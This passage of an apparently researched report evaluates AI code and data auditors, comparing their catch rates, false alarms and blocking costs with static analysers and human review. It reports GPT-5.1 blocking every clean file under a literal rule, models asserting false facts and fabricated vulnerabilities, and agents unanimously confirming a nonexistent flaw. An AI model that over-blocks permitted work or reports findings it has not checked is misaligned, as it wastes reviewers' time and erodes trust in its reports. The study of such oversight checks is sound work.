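The evidence that a second vendor's model catches more errors is weaker. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model in the test, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer.

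### Eight readings of 260 programs

To measure the model's contribution, Dong used 540 short Python problems from two public collections, each with some visible tests and a larger hidden set. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each problem. A solution that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones counted as defective, and one that passed both counted as correct, so the labels did not depend on any model's opinion. This produced 110 defective programs and 910 correct ones, from which the study drew 150. The auditor saw the problem, the visible tests and the program. Because the visible tests had already removed the easy failures, recall here is the share of the harder defects that the auditor caught.

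GPT-5.6 Terra, the auditor that CrossAudit ships with, read each program eight times. A program counted as flagged if at least one reading produced a BLOCKER. A single reading flagged 10.7% of the defective programs on average. Eight readings together flagged 30.0% of the defective programs (95% interval 20.0% to 40.7%) and 16.0% of the correct ones (10.1% to 22.3%). The eighth reading raised recall by 1.93 percentage points, so further readings would probably have caught more defective programs.

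The last column below is derived from these rates using the precision formula from the first section. It assumes that 10% of programs are defective, which is close to the 10.8% among all the solutions that passed the visible tests.

| Auditor and readings | Recall | False-positive rate | Derived precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, one reading | 10.7% | about 4.5% (derived) | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 17% |
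| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings, one added rule | 60.9% | 36.7% | 16% |
| Three models, 20 readings in total | 48.2% | 36.0% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra, four readings | 32.7% | 10.7% | 25% |

The added rule, which required the auditor to find what the visible tests do not cover, doubled recall and more than doubled false positives. In a smaller experiment where the generator could revise its code once, the same rule raised the share of programs that passed the hidden tests by 5.4 percentage points. The interval, −0.9 to 12.1, includes zero, so it is unclear whether more findings led to better programs.

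With eight readings by GPT-5.6 Terra, about five in six blocked programs would be correct. At the prices used earlier, a human reviewer should see any program with a 2% to 80% chance of a defect. Both the flagged programs, at 17%, and the unflagged ones, at 8.5%, fall in that range, so a company with a reviewer would send every program to that person with or without the audit. The flags would change its decisions only if it had no reviewer, in which case it should block programs with more than a 9% chance of a defect.

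Some of the misses may be due to incomplete problem descriptions rather than errors by the auditor. The first three models did not flag 57 of the defective programs in any reading. Two language models acting as raters agreed that in 44 of these cases, the problem description did not determine the answer that the hidden tests expected. An auditor with only that description could not have known the program was wrong, and perhaps should have abstained. The scoring did not allow for abstention, because it recorded each program only as flagged or not flagged.

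### The counting rule reverses a ranking

Dong also tried Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, a stronger model than the generator and from the same vendor. Dong left the generator's vendor undeclared in the settings so that the audit would run. The next table counts the same findings in two ways, with eight readings by each model. Precision is derived, again assuming that 10% of programs are defective.

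| Auditor | What counts as a flag | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Derived precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | BLOCKER only | 33 of 110 (30.0%) | 24 of 150 (16.0%) | 17.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BLOCKER only | 4 of 110 (3.6%) | 5 of 150 (3.3%) | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Any finding | 38 of 110 (34.5%) | 29 of 150 (19.3%) | 16.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Any finding | 65 of 110 (59.1%) | 51 of 150 (34.0%) | 16.2% |

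GPT-5.6 Terra catches eight times as many defective programs as Claude Sonnet 4.6 when only BLOCKER findings count, but Sonnet catches 65 to Terra's 38 when every finding counts. Neither count shows which model is better at finding defects, because the models' false-positive rates differ. Dong planned the first comparison in advance; the second is exploratory.

The models also differed in how much their answers could vary. CrossAudit set Sonnet's temperature to 0, which makes a model's answers nearly identical from one run to the next, but sent no temperature setting to Terra. Repeated readings can add little if they all give the same answer. Going from one reading to eight raised Sonnet's recall by 3.0 points and Terra's by 19.3. Under the BLOCKER rule, the gap between them was 10.1 points with one reading and 26.4 with eight.

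Without an audit, each program would have a 10% chance of being defective, and a BLOCKER from Sonnet gave almost no information beyond that. Subtracting the BLOCKER rows from the others shows that Sonnet raised only ADVISORY findings on 61 defective and 46 correct programs, which gives a precision of 16.7%. Programs with only ADVISORY findings were, if anything, more likely to be defective than those with a BLOCKER, but only nine programs had a BLOCKER, too few to establish a difference. Terra graded at least one finding BLOCKER on 57 of the 67 programs where it found anything, so its grades did little to distinguish between programs.

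Severity is how much a problem would matter if it were real, and confidence is how likely it is to be real. A reviewer can be certain of a spelling mistake and unsure about a flaw that would expose every customer's data. The cost rule needs both, because severity determines how much harm a miss would do and confidence determines the probability $p$. Some older tools report them separately. Real Python's *Bandit* describes a security checker for Python code that gives each issue a severity level and a confidence level.

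CrossAudit uses one grade for both severity and confidence. Dong and Chen allow only two levels because they expect agents to haggle over any more. This concern applies to finer severity levels but not to a separate record of confidence, which a project could use to decide whether a BLOCKER should stop the work or go to a person. The model's stated confidence would need calibration first, for the same reasons that language-model judges' confidence does.

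Models can also grade severity poorly. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested eight language models, some very old, on reports of security bugs. No model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports as low, and seven of the eight rated too many reports as high. A company that stopped work whenever such a model graded a finding as high would stop for many minor problems.

### Findings that recur

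Recurrence across the model's repeated readings of the work may be a better guide to confidence in a finding than the finding's grade. The counts above don't reflect recurrence, since a program counts as flagged whether the model reports a BLOCKER in one of eight readings or in all eight.

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude models on ten small JavaScript projects, five times each, and compared the security problems the models reported with those found by a deterministic scanner. Snyk, the company that did the study, makes the scanner.

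| Findings | Total | In all five runs | In only one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the scanner | 158 | 134 | not reported |
| Did not match | 161 | 22 | 80 |

About half of all the findings matched the scanner, compared with 86% (134 of 156) of the findings that appeared in all five runs. A company that kept only those would lose 24 of the 158 findings that matched and 139 of the 161 that didn't.

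The scoring probably exaggerates this contrast. A finding matched the scanner if it named the right type of problem anywhere in the project. An unmatched finding counted as recurring only if its type, file and line were all the same, so the same problem reported one line higher in the next run counted as new.

Agreement with the scanner also doesn't guarantee that a finding is correct. In one project, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query, but the function only printed the query and never ran it. In another, all 25 runs reported the same kind of flaw, which the scanner had missed and Tal and colleagues think is probably real. Like the hospital agents, a model can repeat a mistake as consistently as it repeats a correct finding.

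### Reports that agree with themselves

A deterministic check is exact about the things it compares but cannot detect errors in anything else. Dong tested this on scientific results, using 74 programs that passed their tests in SciCode, a collection of research programming problems. Dong packaged each program with its inputs, a run log, a results file and a short report. Every package had a clean version and a faulty one.

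In 49 of the faulty packages, the files were inconsistent with each other. For example, a number might have the wrong sign in the report but not in the log. The other 25 were consistent fabrications, in which the log, the results file and the report all contained the same wrong number, off by 5% or by a factor of 1,000.

| Auditor | Inconsistent reports flagged | Consistent fabrications flagged | Clean packages flagged |
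|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic checks | 49 of 49 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 74 |
| Model, four readings | no independent figure | 23 of 25 | 12 of 74 |

The model's performance on the inconsistent reports could not be measured independently because its prompt already contained the results of the deterministic checks. It usually caught the fabrications by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it used a standard measure to calculate the difference between two small probability distributions and got 1, where the report had 1,000. In a later reading, 21 of the 23 findings were judged to have identified the fault correctly, and the other two to have relied on wrong arithmetic.

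Dong and Chen give a clearer example of the same weakness. A model checking a unit conversion chose the right constant and inputs but got the product wrong by up to 0.0018 electronvolts, about 20 times the discrepancy it was meant to judge. A four-line script got it right every time. Rerunning the program was also more reliable than asking a model to do the arithmetic when checking the fabricated results. It caught all but four of the faults in the 74 faulty packages. Those four involved numbers so close to zero that the change fell within the tolerance.

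The model and the scripts performed more similarly on data. The data study drew 280 small tables from four public datasets, including measurements of concrete strength and superconductors. Half of the tables had one planted fault, and the rest were clean. A validator, written only from the column descriptions, checked for impossible values, duplicate rows and similar problems.

| Auditor | Faulty tables flagged (of 140) | Clean tables flagged (of 140) |
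|---|---|---|
| Validator | 92 | 0 |
| Model, four readings | 65 | 4 |
| Either one | 112 | 4 |

The model alone flagged 20 of the faulty tables and described the planted fault in 18 of them. These faults were swapped columns or columns that mixed two units. In one table, the model argued that three atoms whose radii differ by 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6 picometres. The planted fault had converted that value to ångströms. But the model missed all 20 tables with duplicate rows and all 20 with some values shuffled in the column to be predicted, because finding these faults requires comparing many rows.

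The value of a second auditor depends on the flags that only it raises. If 10% of tables were faulty, about 36% of the tables flagged only by the model would be faulty (a derived figure). The validator flagged no clean tables. On this evidence, the validator's findings should block, and findings raised only by the model should go to a person, which is one of the two settings CrossAudit offers. The validator's score is inflated, though, because four of the seven planted faults were kinds it was certain to catch.

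The choice of model mattered even more here. Claude Haiku 4.5, the generator's own model, flagged 67 of the 140 clean tables. For at least 48 of them, its output included a plainly false claim about the file, such as a wrong number of rows.

### What the task description does to false positives

A third study used the SciCode programs themselves, 81 defective and 150 correct. Each program was meant to solve one step of a larger research problem, and the auditor saw no tests. At first, the task description given to the auditor began with the whole problem. After eight readings, the auditor had flagged 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones. Some of its findings were that a program for a single step did not solve the whole problem.

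Dong then reworded the task to name the step as the deliverable, without changing the programs. The false-positive rate fell to 36.0% and recall fell to 72.8%, although one of the two statistical tests left some doubt about the fall in recall. If 10% of programs were defective, precision would rise from about 12% to 18%. With a single reading of the reworded task, recall was 61.7% and the false-positive rate was 19.8%, which would give a precision of about 26% at the same defect rate. As with the short Python problems, extra readings found more defects but made each flag less reliable.

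Other prompt wording has a similar effect. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five older models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. The models often rejected the correct solution, and did so more often when the prompt also asked them to explain the problem and propose a fix. This is a problem for a blocking auditor, because the person whose work it stops needs an explanation. A company could ask for the verdict and the explanation separately, but it would have to test whether that reduces these false rejections.

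### Clean items that were not clean

A false-positive rate is accurate only if the items labeled clean have no errors. In the results study, the model flagged 12 of the 74 packages labeled clean, and eight of those flags proved correct on review. In most of the eight, the report stated that the program had run on inputs from a certain file, but the inputs were written into the program call. Other reports gave the wrong unit. The remaining four flags were based on wrong calculations or, in one case, on a syntax error that did not exist.

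Counting all 12 flags as errors gives a false-positive rate of 16.2%. Removing the eight defective packages from the clean set lowers it to 6.1% (4 of 66). If 10% of reports were consistent fabrications, the model's precision would be 39% at the first rate and 63% at the second. A similar mistake had surfaced in an earlier trial run, when the auditor blocked the packages because no file in them performed the run that the report described. Dong's team added the missing script before the main test.

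The same check on the short Python problems was less favourable to the auditor. In a new set of eight readings, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 20 of the 150 correct programs. The study ran each flagged program and its reference solution on any usable inputs mentioned in the findings. Their outputs differed for two programs and matched for nine, and the findings for the other nine gave no usable input. This leaves 18 of the 20 flags without supporting evidence, though matching outputs on one input don't prove a finding wrong.

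No human rated anything in these studies. The agent that designed them also judged many of the findings after seeing the results. GPT-6 Astra reviewed every report and was also one of the auditors under test. The reviews corrected real errors, but all of them could have missed a mistake that looks right to a language model.

Labels on defective items can be wrong too. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had experts examine SciCode's test problems and found 192 faults that cause correct solutions to fail, affecting 155 of the 287 scored steps. Dong used a step only if at least one of three attempts had passed it, which removes steps that are impossible to pass but not those whose tests accept just one of two valid conventions. If a fifth of the 81 "defective" programs were really correct and the auditor flagged them at the same 36.0% rate as other correct code, its recall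 on the real defects would be 82% instead of 72.8%.

An ambiguous rule can make it unclear whether a whole set of supposedly clean items is really clean. In a trial by Dong and Chen, GPT-5.1 read 30 made-up research files, ten of them clean, and blocked all 30, the same result as a program that blocks everything. Claude models and the deterministic checks blocked none of the ten clean files. The rulebook required a source for "each numeric entry", and some numbers in the clean files had none. Many of GPT-5.1's objections seem to have been literal readings of that rule, although nobody judged them one by one. Whether they were false alarms depends on what the rule meant, so Dong and Chen rewrote it. The trial was exploratory because the list of planted defects had been public from the start.

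CrossAudit's protocol can find such rules before they do damage. A new rule can begin as ADVISORY, meaning the auditor applies it to all work but stops none. The log records how often the rule produces a finding, how often people dispute it and how much work it would have stopped, and a person decides whether to promote it to BLOCKER. That decision requires many cases. The Claude models blocked none of ten clean files, which is compatible with a true false-block rate as high as 26%. For the deterministic checks, which blocked none of 74 clean packages, the corresponding limit is 4%.

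## Code review checks that stop a change and checks that only comment

In CrossAudit, a model grades each finding as blocking or advisory. Google classifies whole checks instead, and *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) gives the conditions for each category. The checks use static analysis, which looks for errors in source code without running it. Some run in the compiler, which turns source code into a working program. A finding there breaks the build, so the programmer must fix it before continuing. Others post comments during code review, when a colleague reads the change before it joins the shared code.

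| | Check that breaks the build | Comment during review |
|---|---|---|
| Effective false positives | None | Under 10% |
| Subject | Correctness only | Anything that could significantly affect code quality |
| Fix | Easy, and automatic if possible | May take more thought, but the comment must give guidance |

Both kinds of check must also be easy to understand. An effective false positive is a reported issue that developers saw but took no positive action on. This includes a real bug that a programmer ignores because the message is unclear, but not a mistaken report that leads the programmer to rewrite the line anyway because the new version reads better. The rate of effective false positives depends on what developers do, and equals one minus precision only if they act on exactly the correct findings.

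Sadowski chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", but it turned out to suit developers and to match the cutoff at other companies. The CrossAudit auditors that read short Python programs had a derived precision of 10% to 25% on their flags. If programmers acted only on the correct flags, they would ignore 75% to 90% of all flags, so none of these auditors would meet the limit even for commenting.

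### Cleaning up before blocking

Even a check for a serious problem shouldn't break the build while old code contains thousands of instances, because everyone who edits an old file would have to fix faults they didn't introduce. Google therefore removes the existing instances first. One of its checks looks for calls to the Java function `checkNotNull` with the arguments in the wrong order. The function should stop the program if a value is missing, but with the order reversed it tests the error message, which is never missing. The team ran the check over the whole codebase, generated a fix for each instance and sent the fixes to the owners of the code. It made the check a compiler error only after the owners had approved all the fixes. Of the developers who received such fixes and answered a survey, 57% were happy to get them, 41% were neutral and 2% were negative.

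Running a check over all the existing code exposes false alarms before they can block a change. When there are too many existing problems to clean up or nobody can automate the fix, Google shows the check's results as review comments, which at least discourages new ones.

Compiler warnings appear early and don't stop the build, but Google's C++ compiler team found that developers ignored them. By January 2018, Google's C++ and Java builds showed no warnings by default, and every result was either an error or a review comment. A comment can still stop a change once a reviewer has judged the finding. The reviewer can click "Please fix" beside it, and reviewers typically withhold approval until the author has dealt with their comments.

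### When the finding arrives

Google reached this arrangement after three failed attempts to use FindBugs, a tool that finds bug patterns in Java programs. In 2006, it ran FindBugs every night and put the results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited because it was outside their usual work. Next, a small team sorted the new warnings by hand and filed bug reports. During one week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of 9,473 warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Many of the others were real bugs that weren't important enough to fix.

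Google's third attempt to use FindBugs posted the warnings as review comments. It ended in 2011, when Google replaced its review tool. Developers had lost trust in FindBugs because of effective false positives, and they didn't all see the same results because each could filter the warnings.

Google later surveyed developers who had run into a compiler error and developers who had received a fix for the same problem in code already checked in. The first group considered 74% of the issues real problems and 6% critical, compared with 21% and 0% in the second group. Sadowski and colleagues attribute the difference to a survivor effect. Tests and review have usually caught the harmful instances in code that is already in use, so the ones left are mostly harmless. A company that tries out a new check on its old code will therefore tend to underestimate how useful the check would be on new changes.

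Facebook had a similar experience with Infer, a static analyser that can trace errors across several files. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) reports that the team first ran Infer every night on the whole Android codebase and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false. When Infer instead commented on changes during review, using the same analysis and with the same false-positive rate, developers fixed over 70% of the issues.

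Developers explained that an overnight report forced them to stop their current work and recall other code, which might not be theirs. During review, they already had the change in mind. The survivor effect may also have contributed, since the overnight list covered old code and the review comments covered only problems that a change introduced.

Nearly everything on the overnight list was an effective false positive by Google's measure. Even the review comments may have exceeded Google's limit, since up to 30% of the issues went unfixed. Facebook tolerates more false alarms for security problems, but it sends those findings to an on-call security engineer instead of directly to the programmer. The engineer expects to sort through doubtful findings and comments on the change only when one is worth raising.

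### The value of a comment

Language models can comment on far more than fixed patterns, so whoever runs them has to decide which findings are worth showing. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that OpenAI trained to maximise

$$pS - H - (1-p)F,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the comment is correct, $S$ is the cost that a correct comment saves, $H$ is the cost of having a person check it, and $F$ is the further damage from a false alarm. A comment is worth posting if this is positive, which means

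$$p > \frac{H+F}{S+F}.$$

Suppose that checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20.

| Comment | Chance it is correct | Minutes saved if correct | Expected value in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible crash | 50% | 60 | 30 − 10 − 10 = +10 |
| Possible crash | 30% | 60 | 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 |
| Possible data leak | 10% | 600 | 60 − 10 − 18 = +32 |
| Spelling mistake in a note | 100% | 5 | 5 − 10 − 0 = −5 |

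The reviewer should report a crash if it is more than 37.5% sure and a data leak if it is more than 4.8% sure. It should never report the spelling mistake, however certain it is. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar example, a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

The same reasoning can show when a finding should block. If the author would fix the problem after reading a comment anyway, blocking adds nothing. Let $a$ be the chance that the author fixes a real problem after a comment, and $D$ the cost of holding up a sound change. Blocking then prevents an extra expected loss of $p(1-a)S$ and adds an expected cost of $(1-p)D$, so it is worthwhile if

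$$p > \frac{D}{D+(1-a)S}.$$

If authors fix 80% of the real problems pointed out to them and a wrongful block wastes two hours, the auditor should block a change over a suspected crash only if it is at least 91% sure, but over a suspected data leak if it is at least 50% sure. If authors fix only 20%, the threshold for a crash drops to 71%. Google faced this situation with compiler warnings and turned some of them into errors.

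### Why OpenAI accepted missed bugs

OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall for precision in its code reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues reason that engineers will bypass a slow or noisy reviewer, even if it could find many bugs. Doctors in hospitals similarly learn to dismiss frequent alerts. A team can adjust the balance by instructing the reviewer to report only critical problems or as many findings as possible.

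When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the rest of the code and run it, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review helped further.

OpenAI also uses automated checks to train the models that write code, where it accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer errors. In training, no engineer has to read each false alarm, and the model may learn to repeat an error that the checker misses. The checker can also receive extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the programmer intended. But if the false alarms follow a pattern, the model can learn to avoid sound code that the checker tends to flag. Trębacz and colleagues warn that this could make the model's code overly cautious or stylised, and they recommend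 against using one checker for both training and deployed review.

### What a change after a comment proves

OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote entirely by itself. People changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. The gap could mean the comments on Codex's work were less accurate, or that people were less willing to revise code they hadn't written.

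Neither figure measures precision. An author may follow a wrong suggestion because it is harmless, because arguing would take longer, or because the comment is worded confidently. At OpenAI, authors often use Codex to address the comments, and Codex uses the same underlying model as the reviewer, so it may well miss the reviewer's mistakes. An author may also leave the code unchanged after a correct comment because the problem is minor or someone plans to fix it later.

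*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) examines records of whether fixes followed comments from Kleene, an AI reviewer at the Japanese company GA technologies. Programmers run Kleene on their own work before asking a colleague to review it. One part of Kleene applies rules extracted from past human reviews. Over 65 days, that part showed 885 comments, of which 190 (21%) were recorded as followed by a fix. But 51 of those 190 came from sessions in an automatic mode, in which Kleene makes the repairs itself. In addition, 58 of the 190, possibly including some of those 51, shared a file and line with a different comment that also had a recorded fix, so one repair may have been counted for both.

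Asada and colleagues read 79 comments that named one of 12 selected rules, including comments Kleene had withheld, and found that 45 contained no request for a change. According to 27 of these, the rule applied, but the code already met the rule's aim or the change could wait. It would be wrong to count such a comment as a failure because the code stayed the same.

### How often AI reviewers comment, and whether they block

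| Reviewer | When it comments | What developers did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On 36% of changes written by Codex | Changed the code after 46% of comments |
| GitHub Copilot | In 71% of reviews | No rate published |
| Anthropic, over 1,000 lines changed | On 84% of changes, 7.5 issues on average | Marked under 1% of findings incorrect |
| Anthropic, under 50 lines changed | On 31% of changes, 0.5 issues on average | Same figure, for all sizes together |
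| Kleene | Shows 58% of the comments it drafts | Fix recorded after 21% of rule-based comments |
| Google AutoCommenter | No rate given | Resolved about 40% of comments |

The Copilot figure comes from GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, published in March 2026, when Copilot did more than a fifth of all code reviews on GitHub. In the other 29% of reviews it posted nothing, which GitHub considers better than noise. InfoQ (2026) reports Anthropic's internal figures. Asada and colleagues cite the estimate for AutoCommenter, a Google system that checks code against the company's written best practices.

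Anthropic's figure of under 1%, far lower than the others, counts only findings that an engineer marked as wrong. It excludes ignored findings, which Google would call effective false positives. OpenAI's results show how much explicit feedback can differ from what authors do. More than 80% of the reactions to its reviewer's comments were positive, but inside OpenAI, authors changed the code after only 52.7% of comments.

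Kleene withheld 5,590 of the 13,287 comments it drafted. It shows a comment only if it judges that the problem could cause a fault or future maintenance work, that the problem would affect others who write the same pattern, and that the argument would persuade the developer. Nobody has checked whether Kleene was right to withhold those 5,590 comments. The third condition also risks hiding real bugs, because a developer may be hard to persuade of them.

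Anthropic's reviewer never blocks a change by itself. According to its official documentation, *Code Review*, every review returns a "neutral" result, which GitHub does not treat as a failure. A team that wants to block changes can have its own software read the number of important findings and stop the change if there are any. The reviewer doesn't approve changes either. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* calls approval "still a human call". Before Anthropic adopted the reviewer, 16% of its changes received substantive review comments, and afterwards 54% did.

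Independent studies of public projects are less encouraging. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 changes. Projects accepted 45.20% of the changes reviewed only by AI and 68.37% of those reviewed only by humans. The study also examined 98 closed changes with only AI reviews. In 60.2% of them, at most 30% of the review comments were useful. AI review may not have caused the lower acceptance rate, since maintainers may not bother to review a change they already plan to reject. The closed changes are also a poor sample of all reviews.

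*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no visible review for 61.38% of 33,596 AI-written changes in popular projects, although a maintainer can read a change without leaving a record. AI agents wrote 71.58% of the comments on the rest.

### A gate with mostly false alarms

A blocking check at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, does not meet Google's rule for such checks. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a static analyser that must scan every change in Tencent's advertising business before the change can enter the codebase. Of the 433 alarms in their dataset, 328 (76%) were false. They put the share above 90% when they included the records they had to discard.

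The gate works only because Tencent pays people to examine every alarm. A developer spends about ten minutes on each, and if the developer decides it is false, a second person spends another ten. In effect, the analyser sends flagged changes to people to judge, as the fail-closed rule did at the software company in the first section.

Du and colleagues tested whether language models that are now old could dismiss the false alarms. The best method used static analysis to find the conditions under which each error could occur, and a model to judge whether those conditions could all hold. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept 75% to 88% of the real bugs, depending on the model.

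The published rates for Claude Opus 4 imply the following results for the 433 alarms. The hours are based on the assumption that a real bug takes one inspection and a false alarm takes two.

| Procedure | False alarms left | Real bugs left | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People inspect every alarm | 328 | 105 | 127 |
| People inspect only what the model keeps | 20 | 92 | 22 |

The model saves about 105 hours but dismisses 13 real bugs, or roughly eight hours saved per bug. Many bugs in an advertising system would cost more than eight hours of labor. Tencent could instead keep the first inspection and let the model's dismissal replace only the second. That would save about 51 hours, and a person would still look at every alarm. Even after filtering, about 18% of the alarms would be false, too many for either of Google's tiers.

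### The cost of unfiltered reports at curl

People who report bugs often have no stake in how long their reports take to check. curl, a program for transferring data over networks, has billions of installations and a small security team. In April 2019, it began paying outsiders who found vulnerabilities. According to figures from lead developer Daniel Stenberg, relayed by the website CoClaw, the programme found 87 vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000, but by early July 2025 only about 5% of that year's reports were genuine. Three or four people spent between 30 minutes and three hours each on every report, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. With 5% of reports genuine, that is 30 to 240 person-hours for each real vulnerability.

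Many of the bad reports came from language models. In the slides for his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg describes one that cited a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. He ended curl's bug bounty payments on January 31, 2026, as he announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

The bad reports then largely disappeared, but the work increased. Except for the 5%, the figures below come from Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) and from *Nödrop* in the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen. The last two rows are derived.

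| | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | One every 50 hours | One a day |
| Share that were vulnerabilities | About 5% | 15–16% |
| Vulnerabilities per week | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Other reports per week | 3.2 | 5.9 |

Precision tripled, but the number of reports that weren't vulnerabilities nearly doubled. About a third of those reports described lesser bugs, which are still useful to know about. The better reports take longer to assess, hours to days each, because the team can no longer dismiss them at a glance.

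It isn't clear that ending the payments improved the reports, since AI tools were improving at the same time. Developers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend.

Models still have trouble telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. In May 2026, curl received a scan by Anthropic's Claude Mythos that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The Japanese trade site @IT reports in *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開* (2026) that one was a real vulnerability, three were limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also listed about 20 findings as ordinary bugs, and hardly any of those were wrong. A team could reasonably trust this auditor's bug reports but check every finding it labels a vulnerability.

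In October, curl received about ten reports a day for several days. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026 announced that the team would handle low- and medium-severity reports in public, where more people can help, and keep only the serious ones private. It also announced a limit of two open change proposals per contributor. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that in November, an Anthropic service that curl had signed up for sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, 44 of them rated low severity. Assessing them at the 2025 rate would take 68 to 540 person-hours, although many came with a suggested fix and a test that reproduces the problem.

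These reports are advisory, as none of them can stop a curl release. An advisory finding saves time only if its recipient can safely skip it. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg explains that the curl team can't skip these reports, because they are now usually accurate and ignoring real vulnerabilities would leave users exposed.

### Trying to disprove a finding before sending it

The sender of a defect report can do some of this work. In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) used AI agents for 31 days to look for defects in security software, compilers and the C++ language standard. The agents tried to disprove each candidate defect before anyone reported it. In the first stage, one agent argued that the defect was real, while two others, which saw the claim but not the argument for it, searched the code for evidence against the claim. More agents then reviewed the surviving candidates,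 followed by a practical test where possible and a final check by a model from another developer.

The process rejected about 135 of 171 candidates, or 79%. Assuming Agarwal would otherwise have sent them all, and each report takes as long to handle as it took curl's team in 2025, the rejections saved maintainers roughly 200 to 1,600 person-hours. The work led to four officially catalogued vulnerabilities and several accepted fixes.

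Agreement among the agents was a poor guide to whether a flaw was real. In an early attempt, more than 80 agents worked on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and ten reviewers unanimously confirmed a flaw that didn't exist. They believed that an attacker could learn about an encrypted message by sending altered copies and watching for differences in how OpenSSL responded. Another agent compiled the program and ran three tests, and the responses the reviewers expected to differ were identical. The reviewers had all assumed that a copy in a valid format would yield the real key, but it yields a wrong key, which fails the next check in the same way as an invalid copy. Agarwal then required a practical test before any report of a security flaw.

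Agents also agreed to reject a real vulnerability, an overflow in the colour-management library lcms2. They argued that triggering it took a 174-megabyte file, which an attacker could hardly deliver. The finding survived only because Agarwal intervened and another agent, told to look for other ways to trigger it, found one that needed 4.8 kilobytes.

The 79% is not a false-positive rate, because nobody knows how many of the rejected candidates were real. Agarwal didn't measure recall or test which stages were necessary. Practical tests can also mislead. One program meant to show a leak in another library detected only its own calculation.

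### When people trust a clean review

A reviewer that flags a change only when its confidence is fairly high will miss many defects, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that the change is sound. In CrossAudit's test on short Python programs, the absence of a flag lowered the chance of a defect only from 10% to 8.5%. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may still treat a clean review as a guarantee.

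Suppose 1,000 changes contain 100 defects and human reviewers catch 60% of them, so 40 get through. The company adds an AI reviewer that catches 40 defects, all of which the authors fix, leaving 60. If the human reviewers are as careful as before and catch 60% of those, 24 get through. But if the clean AI reviews make them less careful and they catch only 30%, 42 get through, which is more than without the AI. The company is worse off whenever human reviewers catch less than a third of the remaining defects.

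OpenAI reports that accepted changes now need bug fixes less often, which suggests that its engineers haven't become much less careful, but it gives no figures. A company could measure how careful its human reviewers are by planting a few known defects in changes that the AI reviewer has passed and counting how many they catch.

*Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) offers a reason to treat a clean review differently from a comment. Wu led development of a system at Apple that answered sales staff's questions about company data. The staff couldn't read database queries, so they couldn't have told a wrong figure from a right one. Wu argues that a model may help decide which question such a system answers but must never influence the figure it returns.

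In Wu's system, a language model helped users complete vague questions. Ordinary code matched each completed question to one of a few thousand templates, and the system restated the question for the user to confirm. Code then turned the confirmed question into a query, and the database calculated the answer. If no template fitted, the system declined and suggested similar questions it could answer. Wu calls this structural abstention, as opposed to statistical abstention, which relies on a confidence threshold. Structural abstention limits the system to questions that someone has prepared for.

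Wu recommends the design only if users take the output as fact, ask the same kinds of questions repeatedly, and lose more from a wrong answer than from a refusal. An analyst who reads the query before trusting the result is better off with a model that drafts freely, because the analyst can catch its mistakes. The design can still fail if users confirm a question without reading it, or if a template contains an error, which produces wrong figures without warning. Wu supports the design with reasoning but publishes no accuracy figures.

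By this reasoning, a review comment is a draft, because the programmer can look at the line of code it points to and disagree. A clean review gives the programmer nothing specific to check, and a gate that uses only the number of findings can't check it either. The reviewer therefore needs to report visibly when it did not examine something or could not decide. Anthropic's reviewer does part of this by showing different messages for a review that found no problems and one that failed. When Copilot leaves no comments, the result is as ambiguous as the empty reports in the first section.

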